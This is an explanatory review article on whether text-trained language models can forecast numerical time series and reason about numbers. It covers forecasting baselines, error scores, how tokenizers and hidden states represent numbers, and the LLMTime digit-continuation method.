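# Text-trained language models as forecasters of numerical time series and as reasoners over numbers

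## Forecasting from numbers alone, and the case against text-trained models

A time series is a list of measurements in time order, such as hourly electricity demand or a shop's monthly sales. Forecasting a series means estimating its next values, and the standard statistical methods can do this from the past values alone. In the early 2020s, researchers began to try large language models on the same task. A language model is a neural network trained mainly on text to predict the next token, the unit it reads and writes, such as a word fragment or a group of digits. Nobody designed these models for forecasting, but they can continue a series written out in digits because it is also a string of text.

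Researchers disagree about how accurate such forecasts are, and why. They also disagree about whether it counts as symbolic reasoning when the same models infer a rule, an equation or a program from numbers.

The mechanism is the same in every case. Given all the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to each token that might come next, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these:

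$$p(u_1,\dots,u_n)=\prod_{j=1}^{n} p(u_j\mid u_1,\dots,u_{j-1}).$$

Training adjusts the network's weights to make this product large on a huge body of text. To generate text, a program draws one token from the model's distribution, appends it and runs the model again. After the prompt "10, 20, 12, 22, 14, 24," the next few tokens serve as a forecast. The weights stay fixed during generation, so the model can pick up the pattern only from the prompt, which is called in-context learning.

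### Series and baselines

A Freie Universität Berlin course page on seasonal decomposition describes the additive model, in which each value is a sum $y_t = T_t + S_t + E_t$. The trend $T_t$ is a long-term rise or fall, the seasonal pattern $S_t$ repeats with a fixed and known period, and $E_t$ is the residual, or noise. For example, the series 10, 20, 12, 22, 14, 24 has a period of 2, a slow upward trend and no noise. Real series contain a lot of noise. If $E_t$ is truly random, no method can forecast it, so noise sets a minimum error, and a bad score may reflect the series more than the forecaster. Errors also tend to grow with the horizon, the number of steps ahead that a forecast reaches.

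A forecasting method is worth running only if it beats a simple rule. *Low-hanging fruit*, a chapter of an open textbook on demand forecasting, describes the simplest such rules. The historical mean is the best possible forecast when values scatter at random around a fixed level. The last-value, or naive, forecast repeats the latest observation over the whole horizon and is optimal for a random walk. The seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from one season earlier, so next January gets last January's figure. It is optimal when each value equals the one a season before plus random noise. The chapter cites work by Morlidge on several businesses, where half of the forecasts did no better than the last-value rule.

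Two stronger baselines estimate weights from the data. ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) first replaces the values with the differences between successive values, if this is needed to remove a trend. It then predicts the next value or difference as a weighted sum of recent ones and recent forecast errors. A linear model in this literature is usually simpler and predicts each future value as a weighted sum of the values in a past window, plus a constant.

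### Scores

The simplest score is the mean absolute error, the average distance between forecast and outcome. Its trouble is scale. An average error of 15 is excellent for a series that averages 2,000 and large for one that averages 30, to take the example in *Error measures*, a later chapter of the same textbook. Percentages look like the obvious repair, but they break down when the true value is zero. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, showed that such measures come out infinite or undefined on quite ordinary series, and proposed the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE. It divides the forecast error by the error that a naive forecast made on the past data, and lower is better. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, use the seasonal version. For a single series with $T$ past values, horizon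 $H$ and period $m$ it is

$$\text{MASE}=\frac{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=T+1}^{T+H}|y_t-\hat y_t|}{\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}|y_t-y_{t-m}|}.$$

For the series 10, 20, 12, 22, 14, 24 with $m=2$, the past seasonal errors are |12 − 10|, |22 − 20|, |14 − 12| and |24 − 22|, which average 2. If the next true value is 16 and a model forecasts 15.5, the error is 0.5 and the MASE is 0.5 / 2 = 0.25. The baselines score as follows on the same step.

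| Forecaster | Forecast | Error | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 15.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Historical mean | 17 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Seasonal naive | 14 | 2 | 1 |
| Last value | 24 | 8 | 4 |
| Linear rule: the value two steps back, plus 2 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

The historical mean does well here because the horizon is short. If the pattern holds and the value one step later is 26, the mean will be off by 9.

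The denominator of MASE varies between studies. The textbook's version uses last-value errors instead of seasonal ones. On this series, last-value errors average 9.2, so the model's MASE would be 0.05 instead of 0.25. A MASE above 1 also doesn't prove that a method failed, because the numerator often covers many steps ahead while the denominator covers only one. *Error measures* cites competitive methods that scored 1.38 on monthly data and 2.28 on yearly data.

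MASE judges a single number per step. Many forecasters give a distribution instead, and for those the common score is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. If $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most $z$, and $y$ is the outcome,

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbb{1}[z\ge y]\big)^2\,dz .$$

Lower is again better, and for a forecast that puts all its probability on one value, the CRPS is the absolute error. If the outcome is 16, a forecast that splits its probability evenly between 15 and 17 scores 0.5, while an even split between 10 and 22 scores 3. Both forecasts are centred on 16, so a score for point forecasts would be the same for both. Some benchmarks, including *fev-bench*, score a few quantiles instead, which is a closely related measure.

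A skill score is one minus the ratio of the forecaster's error, on any of these measures, to a baseline's. A score of 1 means a perfect forecast, zero means one no better than the baseline, and a negative score means a worse one. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, describes it as the share of the possible improvement over the baseline that a system achieves. The error of 15.5 in the table gives a skill score of 0.75 against the seasonal naive forecast and 0.94 against the last value, so a skill score is nearly meaningless without its baseline. Shchur and colleagues use seasonal naive as the baseline, while *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) uses the last value. Both average over tasks by taking the geometric mean of the error ratios, so a forecaster with half the baseline's error on one task and double on another gets an overall skill score of zero.

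### Three uses of a language model

The simplest way to forecast with a language model is to have it write the forecast itself. *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMTime, a method that has the model continue the series as a string of digits.

Other researchers use a pretrained language model as a backbone inside a larger forecasting network. New layers convert stretches of the series into vectors, the language model's layers process the vectors, and another new layer outputs numbers. The researchers train at least the new layers on time series. Such a system may never process a digit token, and its accuracy comes from some mixture of the text training and the later training on series.

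The model can also propose a rule, a formula or a piece of code for ordinary software to run. That software does the arithmetic, and it can fit constants or reject a proposal that fails on past data. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, covers systems ranging from models given bare digit strings to agents that write forecasting code and improve it by evolutionary search.

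A result about one use often doesn't carry over to another. Results about time-series foundation models, which are trained on many real or synthetic series and forecast new ones without retraining, often don't carry over either. Some of these models use a language model's architecture. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence Behind Zero-Shot Time-Series Forecasting*, point out that "zero-shot" covers both these models and unmodified text models, since it means only that the system wasn't trained on the target data. If a model trained on time series outperforms other forecasters, that isn't evidence about what models learn from text.

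### The case against

The argument against text-trained models concerns history-only forecasting, where the model gets only past values, without a description, related series or news. It rests on four premises, and an experiment could undermine any of them.

Text tokens represent numbers poorly. A tokenizer builds its vocabulary from frequencies in text, where, according to *Beyond Tokenization* (2026), numbers are rare and most individual numbers are even rarer. Two nearby values can therefore be split into quite different tokens, which obscures how close they are. *Speaking Numbers to LLMs* (2026) describes the problem as a mismatch between continuous values and discrete tokens. Using one token per digit helps only in part, since 199 and 200 differ at every digit position. A researcher can test how much tokenization matters by changing only how the numbers are written, while keeping the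 model and the series fixed. If accuracy hardly changes, tokenization explains little of the model's forecasting performance.

The training objective ignores numerical distance. A language model learns by minimising cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the correct token. *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* (2026) criticises this objective for rewarding only exact matches. If the correct digit is 2, a prediction of 9 is penalised as much as a prediction of 1, as *From Pixels to Feelings* (2025) illustrates.

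This second premise is easy to overstate. Cross-entropy is lowest, on average, when the predicted probabilities match the real frequencies. If values near 2 are common in some context, a model with enough examples can learn to put weight near 2. The objective does not encode in advance which numbers are close together, so the premise is really a claim about how much numerical data a model needs. Some newer losses do encode closeness. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (2025) describes Number Token Loss, which adds a penalty that grows with the distance between the predicted and the true number, and *DEL* (2026) proposes another loss for digits. Training two otherwise identical models, one with such a penalty and one without, would show how much difference the penalty makes.

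The training data for language models contain few raw time series, since text describes sales far more often than it lists long runs of sales figures. The data do include tables and server logs, though, and even a small share of an enormous corpus may contain a lot of numbers. To measure how much training on text helps forecasting, researchers can compare models that share an architecture but were pretrained on text, on time series, or not at all.

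When a series is forecast from its history alone, without names or units, a language model cannot use its main advantage, which is its knowledge of the world. A model told that a series is monthly ice-cream sales in Oslo can draw on what it learned from text about summers and ice cream, but that knowledge doesn't help if it sees only 10, 20, 12, 22. Unlike the points about tokens and loss, this argument attributes the problem to missing context rather than to a defect in the model. If this is right, a true description of the series should improve the forecast, and a false one should harm it.

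If all four premises hold, a model built for time series should beat a language model of the same size, but the language model could still match or beat the seasonal naive forecast. The premises also apply unevenly across the three uses. The objections about tokens and loss mostly don't apply to a backbone with its own numerical inputs and outputs, and a model that writes code leaves the arithmetic to a computer.

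### The case for

The opposing case starts from the theorem that any probabilistic predictor can be turned into a lossless compressor, which Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) explain in *Language Modeling Is Compression*. Arithmetic coding uses about $-\log_2 p$ bits to encode a symbol to which the predictor assigned probability $p$, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/8 takes three. The expected total is the cross-entropy, the same quantity that language-model training minimises. Training a language model therefore means training a compressor, an idea that *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) traces to Claude Shannon's work of 1948.

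Compression exploits regularities such as repetition and simple progression, which can occur in any kind of sequence. Gruver and colleagues argue that language models' preference for compressible patterns extends well beyond language, and that a bias towards simple, repetitive continuations suits seasonal series well.

The ideal version of this argument is the Solomonoff predictor, a theoretical construction that mixes every predictor a programmer could write in some fixed language. A predictor $q$ whose program is $\ell(q)$ bits long gets weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so short programs count most. The mixture $S$ then satisfies, for every such $q$ and every sequence $x$,

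$$-\log_2 S(x)\le -\log_2 q(x)+\ell(q).$$

If a 100-bit program captures the rule behind a series, encoding the series with the mixture takes at most 100 more bits than encoding it with that rule, however long the series is.

No actual language model is a Solomonoff predictor, and the theorem equates prediction and compression only on the same data. It does not establish whether a compressor trained on English will do well on electricity demand. Delétang and colleagues themselves note that no lossless compressor can shorten every sequence, which is why engineers build separate ones for audio and images. Whether learning from text transfers to other sequences is an empirical question. If it does, a network with text-trained weights should beat the same network with random weights on sequences unrelated to text. Its advantage should also be largest on clean, regular series, because noise does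 not compress. The cases for and against text-trained models could both be partly right, since a model may detect a pattern and still lose precision when it writes the next value.

### What would count as symbolic reasoning

Even the Solomonoff predictor averages over programs and outputs probabilities, never a program. Good forecasts alone therefore cannot show that a model is a symbolic reasoner, meaning a system that finds an explicit rule, equation or program behind data and applies it to new cases.

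The rule for the series in the table is $y_t = y_{t-2} + 2$. A model that outputs 16 may have inferred this rule, or may have continued 10, 12, 14 because that run is common in text. The label gains support if the model writes the rule in executable form and the rule then predicts values that the model had no access to. It gains more support if the model applies the rule to new starting values, such as 307, 41, which continue as 309, 43, and keeps to it over a long horizon. The model's own forecasts should also agree with the rule it wrote, since otherwise it may not be using that rule to forecast. The label would lose support if the model failed on unfamiliar digits under the same rule, or succeeded only on textbook formulas that it could have memorised.

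A language model's contribution is harder to measure when other software takes part. Suppose the model proposes a hundred formulas, and a solver fits the constants and keeps the best one. The combined system may well meet the definition while the language model contributes little more than guesses. Replacing the model with a random formula generator, given the same number of attempts, would show how much it contributed.

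## How numbers become tokens and internal vectors

A language model converts each token into a vector and calculates by changing that vector layer by layer. The case against text-trained forecasters begins with the claim that tokens represent numbers poorly. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the tokenization of numbers a persistent bottleneck because tokenizers often break numbers up in ways that disrupt place value. Researchers can examine the model's vectors to see how much of a number's value they still contain.

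### From digits to tokens

Most tokenizers use some form of byte-pair encoding. As Singh and Strouse explain in *Tokenization counts* (2024), the vocabulary starts with single characters. A program counts every pair of neighbouring tokens in a large body of text, adds the most frequent pair to the vocabulary as a new token and merges that pair wherever it occurs. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a set size. To split new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order. If "2" followed by "0" is very common, perhaps because it appears in many years, "20" becomes a token early, and "201" may follow.

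This procedure does not depend on a number's value. GPT-3's vocabulary has a single token for 710 but none for 711. In an example from Gruver and colleagues, GPT-3's tokenizer splits 42235630 into 422, 35 and 630. The first token stands for 42,200,000, the second for 35,000 and the third for 630. Another eight-digit number may split at different places, so to read a number the model has to work out each token's place value from the lengths of the tokens after it.

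Later tokenizers are more regular. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have a token for every string of one, two or three digits, and their tokenizer splits longer numbers into groups of three digits, starting from the left. PaLM, Mistral and the first two generations of Llama use one token per digit. Llama 3.1 switched to groups of three from the left, according to *IGC* (2025), which adds a calculator module to that model. Developers have not settled on one scheme. Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) show in *1,729 vs. १७२९* that GPT-4o splits numbers into groups of up to three digits and Gemini 2.5 Pro splits them into single digits.

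| Number | One token per digit | Threes from the left | Threes from the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 999 | 9, 9, 9 | 999 | 999 |
| 1000 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 100, 0 | 1, 000 |
| 1001 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 100, 1 | 1, 001 |
| 8302080 | 8, 3, 0, 2, 0, 8, 0 | 830, 208, 0 | 8, 302, 080 |

Going from 999 to 1000 adds only 1 but changes every token under all three schemes, and usually the number of tokens too. The next step, from 1000 to 1001, changes only the last token. When digits are grouped in threes from the left, 1000 also starts with the same token as 100 and 10000. A series that drifts past 1000 therefore changes its written form abruptly, even though the quantity changes gradually.

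The direction of grouping matters because it determines which digits share a token. When grouping starts from the right, the last token always holds the hundreds, tens and units. When it starts from the left, as *IGC* points out, a digit's place value depends on the length of the whole number, which the model cannot determine from any single token.

Singh and Strouse measured the effect on addition. They gave the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers, with eight solved examples in the prompt. Writing the numbers with commas forces the tokenizer to group digits from the right, since no token contains both a digit and a comma. Accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4. Other separators, such as "#", worked about as well, so the gain didn't come from the familiar look of numbers like 8,302,080. Separators that kept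 the grouping from the left did not help, which rules out the extra tokens to compute with as the cause.

The errors were related to the token boundaries. When a sum has more digits than either input, grouping digits from the left misaligns the answer's tokens with those of the inputs. In 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, for example, the inputs split as 830, 208, 0 and 352, 945, 6, but the answer splits as 118, 315, 36. GPT-3.5 solved only 8.25% of such problems. In nearly all its failures, it got the first three digits right but the fourth, which is the first digit of the second token, wrong.

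This is good evidence that tokenization can cause errors, since only the way the numbers were written changed. However, it concerns exact arithmetic in models that are now old, and the gap was already smaller in GPT-4. When the examples in the prompt showed the problem being rewritten with commas before it was solved, the same models were nearly as accurate as on problems that had commas from the start.

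Familiarity with the notation may affect accuracy more than the number of tokens per digit. Reddy and colleagues wrote the same 336 arithmetic problems in 20 other numeral scripts, such as Devanagari and Thai, and average accuracy fell by 66% to 87%, depending on the model. They then used a regression to separate the effect of the script from that of the number of tokens per digit. Each extra token per digit lowered the log-odds of a correct answer by about 0.2, while an unfamiliar script lowered them by 1.3 to 3.5.

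### From tokens to vectors

The model looks up each token in a learned table of vectors, called embeddings. The embedding of 999 has no built-in relation to that of 998, so any similarity between them has to come from training. Each layer $l$ of the network then adds two terms to the vector at each position:

$$h^{l}=h^{l-1}+a^{l}+m^{l}.$$

The attention term $a^l$ brings in information from earlier positions, and $m^l$ is the output of a smaller network that processes each position separately. The running total $h^l$ is called the hidden state. If a number spans several tokens, the hidden state at its last token is the first that can reflect the whole number.

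To find out what a hidden state contains, researchers fit a probe, a simple function that predicts some property of the number, such as its tens digit, from the hidden state. They then test the probe on numbers left out of the fitting. High accuracy means the state contains the property in an easily extracted form, but it does not show that the model uses the property.

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) starts from a pattern in the mistakes of Llama 3 8B. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which is 833, a model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had exactly one wrong digit, often not the last. If a model stored a number as a point on a line and read it with a small error, its wrong answers would usually be close to the correct one.

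They therefore tested whether each digit has its own circle in the hidden state. Their probes map the state to two coordinates per digit, and the target for a digit $d$ is

$$\big(\cos(2\pi d/10),\ \sin(2\pi d/10)\big).$$

If each digit is represented as an angle on its own circle, the number 375 corresponds to 108°, 252° and 180°. On numbers up to 2,000, the probes recovered every digit in 91% of cases for Llama 3 8B and 92% for Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers. In most other bases, accuracy stayed below 20%. Probes that represented the whole value as an angle on a single circle were correct in less than 1% of cases. The two models have different tokenizers, and Llama's has a single token for every number up to 999, so Llama could have stored these numbers without separating their digits.

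A digit code resists noise. A 1% error turns 120 into 121 on a number line, but it is too small to move any digit to the next position on its circle. When a digit does change, the error can be large. Writing 633 instead of 833 is an error of 200, which would look like a sudden drop in a forecast. The circle also makes 9 and 0 neighbours, so 999 and 1000 are closer in this code than they appear from their tokens.

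Levy and Geva tested whether Llama uses these circles by moving one digit's coordinates to the opposite side of its circle, which should turn 375 into 325, and having the model continue from the altered state. The output was exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, and about half of the outputs were close to it. An earlier method that treats the value as a point on a line succeeded in less than 1% of cases. The digit circles affect the output, but the model probably also stores the number in some other way.

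### The helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed a formula for the whole vector. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For a number $a$, they model the hidden state as

$$h_a^l = C\,B(a)^\top,$$

$$B(a)=\Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\Big],\qquad T=[2,5,10,100].$$

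$B(a)$ consists of nine numbers, and $C$ is a matrix fitted to map them to the hidden state. The first number grows linearly with $a$. The other eight form four pairs that each trace a circle as $a$ increases, and a circle combined with linear growth makes a helix. The circle with period 10 gives the units digit, the one with period 2 shows whether $a$ is odd, and the one with period 100 gives the position of $a$ within its hundred.

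When numbers are represented as points on a circle, adding them means rotating around it. On the circle with period 10, 27 is at 0.7 of a turn and 15 is at 0.5. Together they make 1.2 turns, which ends at the same point as 0.2 of a turn and gives 2, the units digit of 42. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that all three models add in this way.

To test the formula, they ran a model on a sum with the wrong first number, replaced the hidden state at that number with the helix for the right one, and measured how much the right answer's score rose. In GPT-J it rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the true hidden state. A general statistical summary of the state, also with nine dimensions, raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial in $a$ raised it by 3.09. The helix therefore captures most of what GPT-J uses for addition. It did worse than the general summary on whole-number division by 5,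 multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so the model probably also uses something else for these tasks.

GPT-J's internal vectors for numbers also jump sharply at 100 along their main direction of variation, although its tokenizer gives every number up to 361 a single token. A series that passes from two digits to three may therefore have a break in the model's internal representation even where the tokenizer introduces none.

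### How general the codes are

Similar wave patterns occur across model families. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared the number embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families and found that all eight had the same 63 strongest frequencies. They also built a probe from sine waves and tested it on numbers in ordinary text on subjects such as medicine and cooking. The probe recovered the exact value of held-out numbers more than 90% of the time in most layers and models. Its weakest results were mainly in the first and last layers.

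In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the probe recovered the second-to-last token of a number from the hidden state at the last token with 99% accuracy. But accuracy dropped quickly for numbers longer than three tokens, and was close to zero for the fifth token back. Long strings of digits may therefore reduce the precision of the input as well as take up space in the prompt.

But wave patterns alone are weak evidence of numerical structure. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, including plain counts of how often each number appears in text. So they also tested whether a linear probe could extract remainders from the embeddings. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, had a stronger peak at period 10 than a transformer trained on the same text, but a probe of its embeddings did no better than chance.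 The scores below are for transformers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Model | Modulo 2 | Modulo 10 | Modulo 3 | Modulo 7 | Modulo 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 99.4 | 99.9 | −3.5 | −9.4 | −6.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 34.3 | −7.1 | −2.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | −10.2 | 10.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion) | 100.0 | 99.9 | 98.8 | 84.4 | 92.0 |

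A number's remainder modulo 2, 5 or 10 depends only on its last digit, whereas its remainder modulo 3, 7 or 9 depends on all its digits. Accuracy for moduli 3, 7 and 9 is mostly near chance, although several models encode remainders modulo 3 and the largest model encodes all three. These periods are along the number line, not in time, so the table doesn't imply that models miss weekly cycles.

The same experiments show that models learn about the structure of numbers partly from the words around them, so they can learn from ordinary prose even if it contains few time series. When Fu and colleagues trained a small transformer on text in which they had replaced the numbers in each document with runs of numbers from other documents, the score modulo 10 fell from 85.4 to 28.8.

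### Correct values and wrong answers

The way a tokenizer splits a number cannot fully explain a model's wrong answer if a probe can still read the number's value from the hidden state. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters which of two numbers was larger, such as 5.7 × 10² or 580. Linear probes on the hidden states picked the larger number with 93.5% to 98.9% accuracy, but the models' written answers were right only 50% to 70% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B almost always answered with the second number, regardless of the values.

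The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the probes were trained on this exact task and the models saw only one example. Fine-tuning raised the models' average accuracy from 57.3% to 91.6%, and to 94.8% when the training also rewarded internal vectors from which the comparison could be read. Most of the gap therefore came from the models' lack of practice in using information they already had. The models made errors only when the two numbers were in different notations. A time series normally keeps to one notation, so forecasters shouldn't expect this mistake.

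Calculation shows a similar gap. Štefánik and colleagues report a test in which a model solved only 5.9% of division problems, yet in 94.4% of its failures a probe could read the right answer from at least one layer. This criterion is generous because any layer counts. They also corrected up to 30% of errors in multiplication and 42% in division by pushing the hidden state towards the pattern for the right answer. This requires knowing the answer, so it isn't a practical remedy, but it suggests that many errors arise after the model has read the input.

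The input is still partly responsible for forecasting errors, because forecasting needs precise values. Yuchi and colleagues could read a number's rough size from Mistral 7B with a typical error of 2.3% on artificial prompts and 19% in scientific papers. For two numbers within about 15% of each other, comparing these estimates to find the larger was no better than guessing. Neighbouring values in a series are often closer than that, so a forecast has to rely on the more precise encoding of digits.

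### Tokens as targets

Tokenization also determines what the model has to produce, and Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) argue in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* that this matters more than how the input is split. A model with a single token for 578 must choose it from 1,000 candidates in one step, and training gives 579 no credit for its two correct digits. A model that writes 5, 7 and 8 separately makes three choices among ten digits and gets a training signal for each.

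Existing models use one tokenizer for both input and output, so Baeumel and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on three-digit addition and varied the input and output tokenization separately. The models wrote the units digit first, so that each digit depended only on what came before it. For each combination, the table shows the share of sums that the five best training checkpoints got exactly right.

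| | Output: one token per digit | Output: one token per number |
|---|---|---|
| Input: one token per digit | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| Input: one token per number | 0.986 | 0.853 |

They conclude that the output side drives performance and that the input hardly matters. The speed and reliability of training fit this conclusion, but these accuracies do not. Whole-number output lowers accuracy by 13 percentage points when the input also uses whole numbers, but by only one point when the input uses digits. Whole-number input lowers accuracy by almost the same amounts, depending on the output format. At least in the best runs, accuracy therefore falls substantially only when both sides use whole numbers.

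Probe evidence supports their argument better. Just before the answer, models that wrote one digit at a time had computed little beyond the next digit, while models that wrote whole numbers had computed all three digits. This difference depended on the output format, not the input.

A forecast written in the usual order starts with the leading digit. To choose between 999 and 1000, a model that writes one digit at a time must determine the whole value before it writes the first digit, although the loss at that step covers only that digit. When Baeumel and colleagues repeated their experiment in the usual order, the digit-writing models computed some of the later digits in advance. Probe accuracy for the second digit rose from 0.11 to 0.29 with digit input and from 0.12 to 0.69 with whole-number input.

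This complicates comparisons between language models, because a difference in numerical skill may partly come from a difference in tokenizers. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning and found that 11 mentioned how the models split numbers, while 83 compared models with different splitting schemes without mentioning it.

### New embeddings for numbers

A better embedding should help if the input is part of the problem. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) puts a special token before each number and computes that token's embedding from the number's value, so the model receives the magnitude before any digits. When the model writes a number, the value isn't known yet, so a small network estimates the embedding from the current hidden state.

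Adding information about a number's magnitude raised the share of exactly correct answers from 0.687 to 0.724 in models with GPT-2's architecture, trained from scratch on arithmetic with one token per digit. Division improved most, from 0.464 to 0.646, and multiplication rose from 0.245 to 0.367, but accuracy on remainders fell slightly. Magnitude information thus helps even when each digit has its own token, though the experiment included no forecasting and no pretrained model.

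*Speaking Numbers to LLMs* proposes TempoWave, which replaces the embeddings of the ten digits with fixed vectors built by sampling several wavelets (short wave-shaped functions) at several scales. To test it on forecasting, the team fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 language model on five datasets that pair time series with descriptions, dates or news. The system had the best score on 7 of 10 measures, and the paper reports that it reduced mean absolute error by an average of 7.0% compared with the best earlier system. With the same Qwen model, TempoWave also beat an embedding based on sine waves on all ten measures.

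Better number embeddings probably don't explain the whole 7.0%. TempoWave supplies ten vectors, one per digit, and an ordinary embedding table could in principle learn the same ones. Unlike the value-aware token, it gives the model no direct signal of a number's overall size. Much of the accuracy also came from the added context. Without it, the system's mean absolute error was lower than the best earlier result on only one of the five datasets, the Bitcoin series. The main results don't compare the system with the same Qwen model using its ordinary digit tokens, a comparison that would isolate the effect of the wavelets.

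## Forecasting by continuing a string of digits

LLMTime, the method of Gruver and colleagues, does not change the language model or its number embeddings. A program writes the series as a string formatted for the tokenizer, the model continues the string, and the program converts the continuation back into numbers.

### The procedure

The program first shifts and rescales the values:

$$x_t\mapsto \frac{x_t-b}{a},\qquad b=\min_t x_t-\beta\,(\max_t x_t-\min_t x_t),$$

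where $a$ is the $\alpha$-percentile of the shifted values $x_t-b$. With $\alpha=0.9$, about a tenth of the rescaled values are above 1. Dividing by the maximum would be simpler, but then no value in the prompt would exceed 1. The larger values give the model examples of numbers that gain a digit, so it can also forecast values higher than any in the history.

Next, the program keeps a fixed number of decimals and drops the decimal point, which is then redundant. With two decimals, 0.123, 1.23 and 12.3 become 12, 123 and 1230. Commas separate the time steps. For GPT-3, the program also puts a space between digits, which forces the tokenizer to use one token per digit. Llama 2 already uses one token per digit, and adding spaces made its forecasts worse.

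The series 10, 20, 12, 22, 14, 24 with $\alpha=0.9$ and $\beta=0$ gives $b=10$ and $a=13$, halfway between the two largest shifted values. The prompt for GPT-3 is "0 , 7 7 , 1 5 , 9 2 , 3 1 , 1 0 8 ,". If the model continues with "4 6", the program reads this as 0.46 and returns 0.46 × 13 + 10 = 15.98. It cannot return 16, because the values it can write are 0.13 apart. A third decimal would reduce the gap to 0.013 but use another token per value, and only about 300 values fitted into GPT-3's context window.

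The program then draws about 20 continuations. The median at each step is the point forecast, and the 10th and 90th percentiles give an 80% interval. With 20 samples, only about two fall beyond each end, so the interval's limits are rough estimates.

### Digit probabilities as a density

The digit probabilities also define a forecast distribution without any sampling. With three decimals, the digits 537 stand for every value from 0.537 up to 0.538. Suppose the model gives probability 0.4 to a first digit of 5, 0.3 to a 3 after the 5, and 0.2 to a 7 after 53. Then

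$$P(0.537\le x<0.538)=P(5)\,P(3\mid 5)\,P(7\mid 53)=0.4\times0.3\times0.2=0.024.$$

Spreading this probability evenly over a bin of width 0.001 gives a density of 0.024 / 0.001 = 24. A density can exceed 1, since only the area under it has to equal 1. With $n$ decimals in base $B$, each bin has width $B^{-n}$, so a value $x$ in a bin with probability $P_k$ has

$$p(x)=P_k\,B^{n},\qquad \log p(x)=\log P_k+n\log B.$$

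The program divides the density by $a$ to return to the original units. With $a=13$, the density of 24 becomes about 1.85 and the bin becomes 0.013 wide, so its probability is still 0.024. The model may also assign some probability to words or other symbols. Gruver and colleagues set those probabilities to zero and scale up the rest, or approximate this step when a company's interface returns only the most likely tokens.

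A model that writes a number as three digits can choose among a thousand bins, and its distribution over those bins can have any shape. If demand will be near either 0.2 or 0.8, the distribution over the first digit can have two peaks, which a single bell curve cannot represent. Gruver and colleagues trained a small network to write numbers digit by digit, using 200 samples from each of several hard-to-fit distributions, and it matched or beat standard methods such as mixtures of bell curves.

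More digits are not always better. Song and Bahri (2025), in *Decoding-based Regression*, derived the expected squared error of such a density when a model learns it from $N$ samples with $k$ binary digits. Apart from small terms, it is

$$\frac{2^{-2k}}{12}\int_0^1 f'(y)^2\,dy+\frac{2^k}{N},$$

where $f$ is the true density. The first term comes from bins that are too wide to follow the curve, and the second from bins that contain too few samples. Each extra binary digit divides the first term by four and doubles the second. For 16,384 samples from a bell curve, the best choice was about five binary digits, or 32 bins.

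The formula assumes a model that can fit any set of bin probabilities exactly. With 1,024 samples and more than nine binary digits, an actual digit-writing network had a lower error than the formula predicts. Song and Bahri suggest that training favours smooth distributions, in which neighbouring bins have similar probabilities. If so, the network learns something about which numbers are close together, even though its loss function does not take numerical distance into account.

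### The results of 2023

Gruver and colleagues tested LLMTime with GPT-3 and Llama 2 70B on three public collections of time series. LLMTime had the lowest or second-lowest mean absolute error on each collection, although most of its competitors had trained on that data. On the eight series in the Darts collection, it also had a better CRPS and likelihood than ARIMA and several neural forecasters. Among language models without chat training, those that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of exam questions, forecast better.

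The averages combine very different results. On the collection with the longest series, LLMTime was the best method on some datasets and the worst on others, and its relative accuracy fell slightly when the horizon grew from 96 to 192 steps. The team tested only the last part of each of these series to save computation.

GPT-3 may also have seen the public datasets in training. The team therefore tested it on Istanbul traffic, the share price of the chipmaker TSMC and Turkish electricity demand, all recorded after GPT-3's training data ended in September 2021. It matched or beat the competing methods on the last 30 values of each series. Verbatim memorization is therefore an unlikely explanation for its accuracy, though three series are a small sample and LLMTime had not yet been tested under controlled noise.

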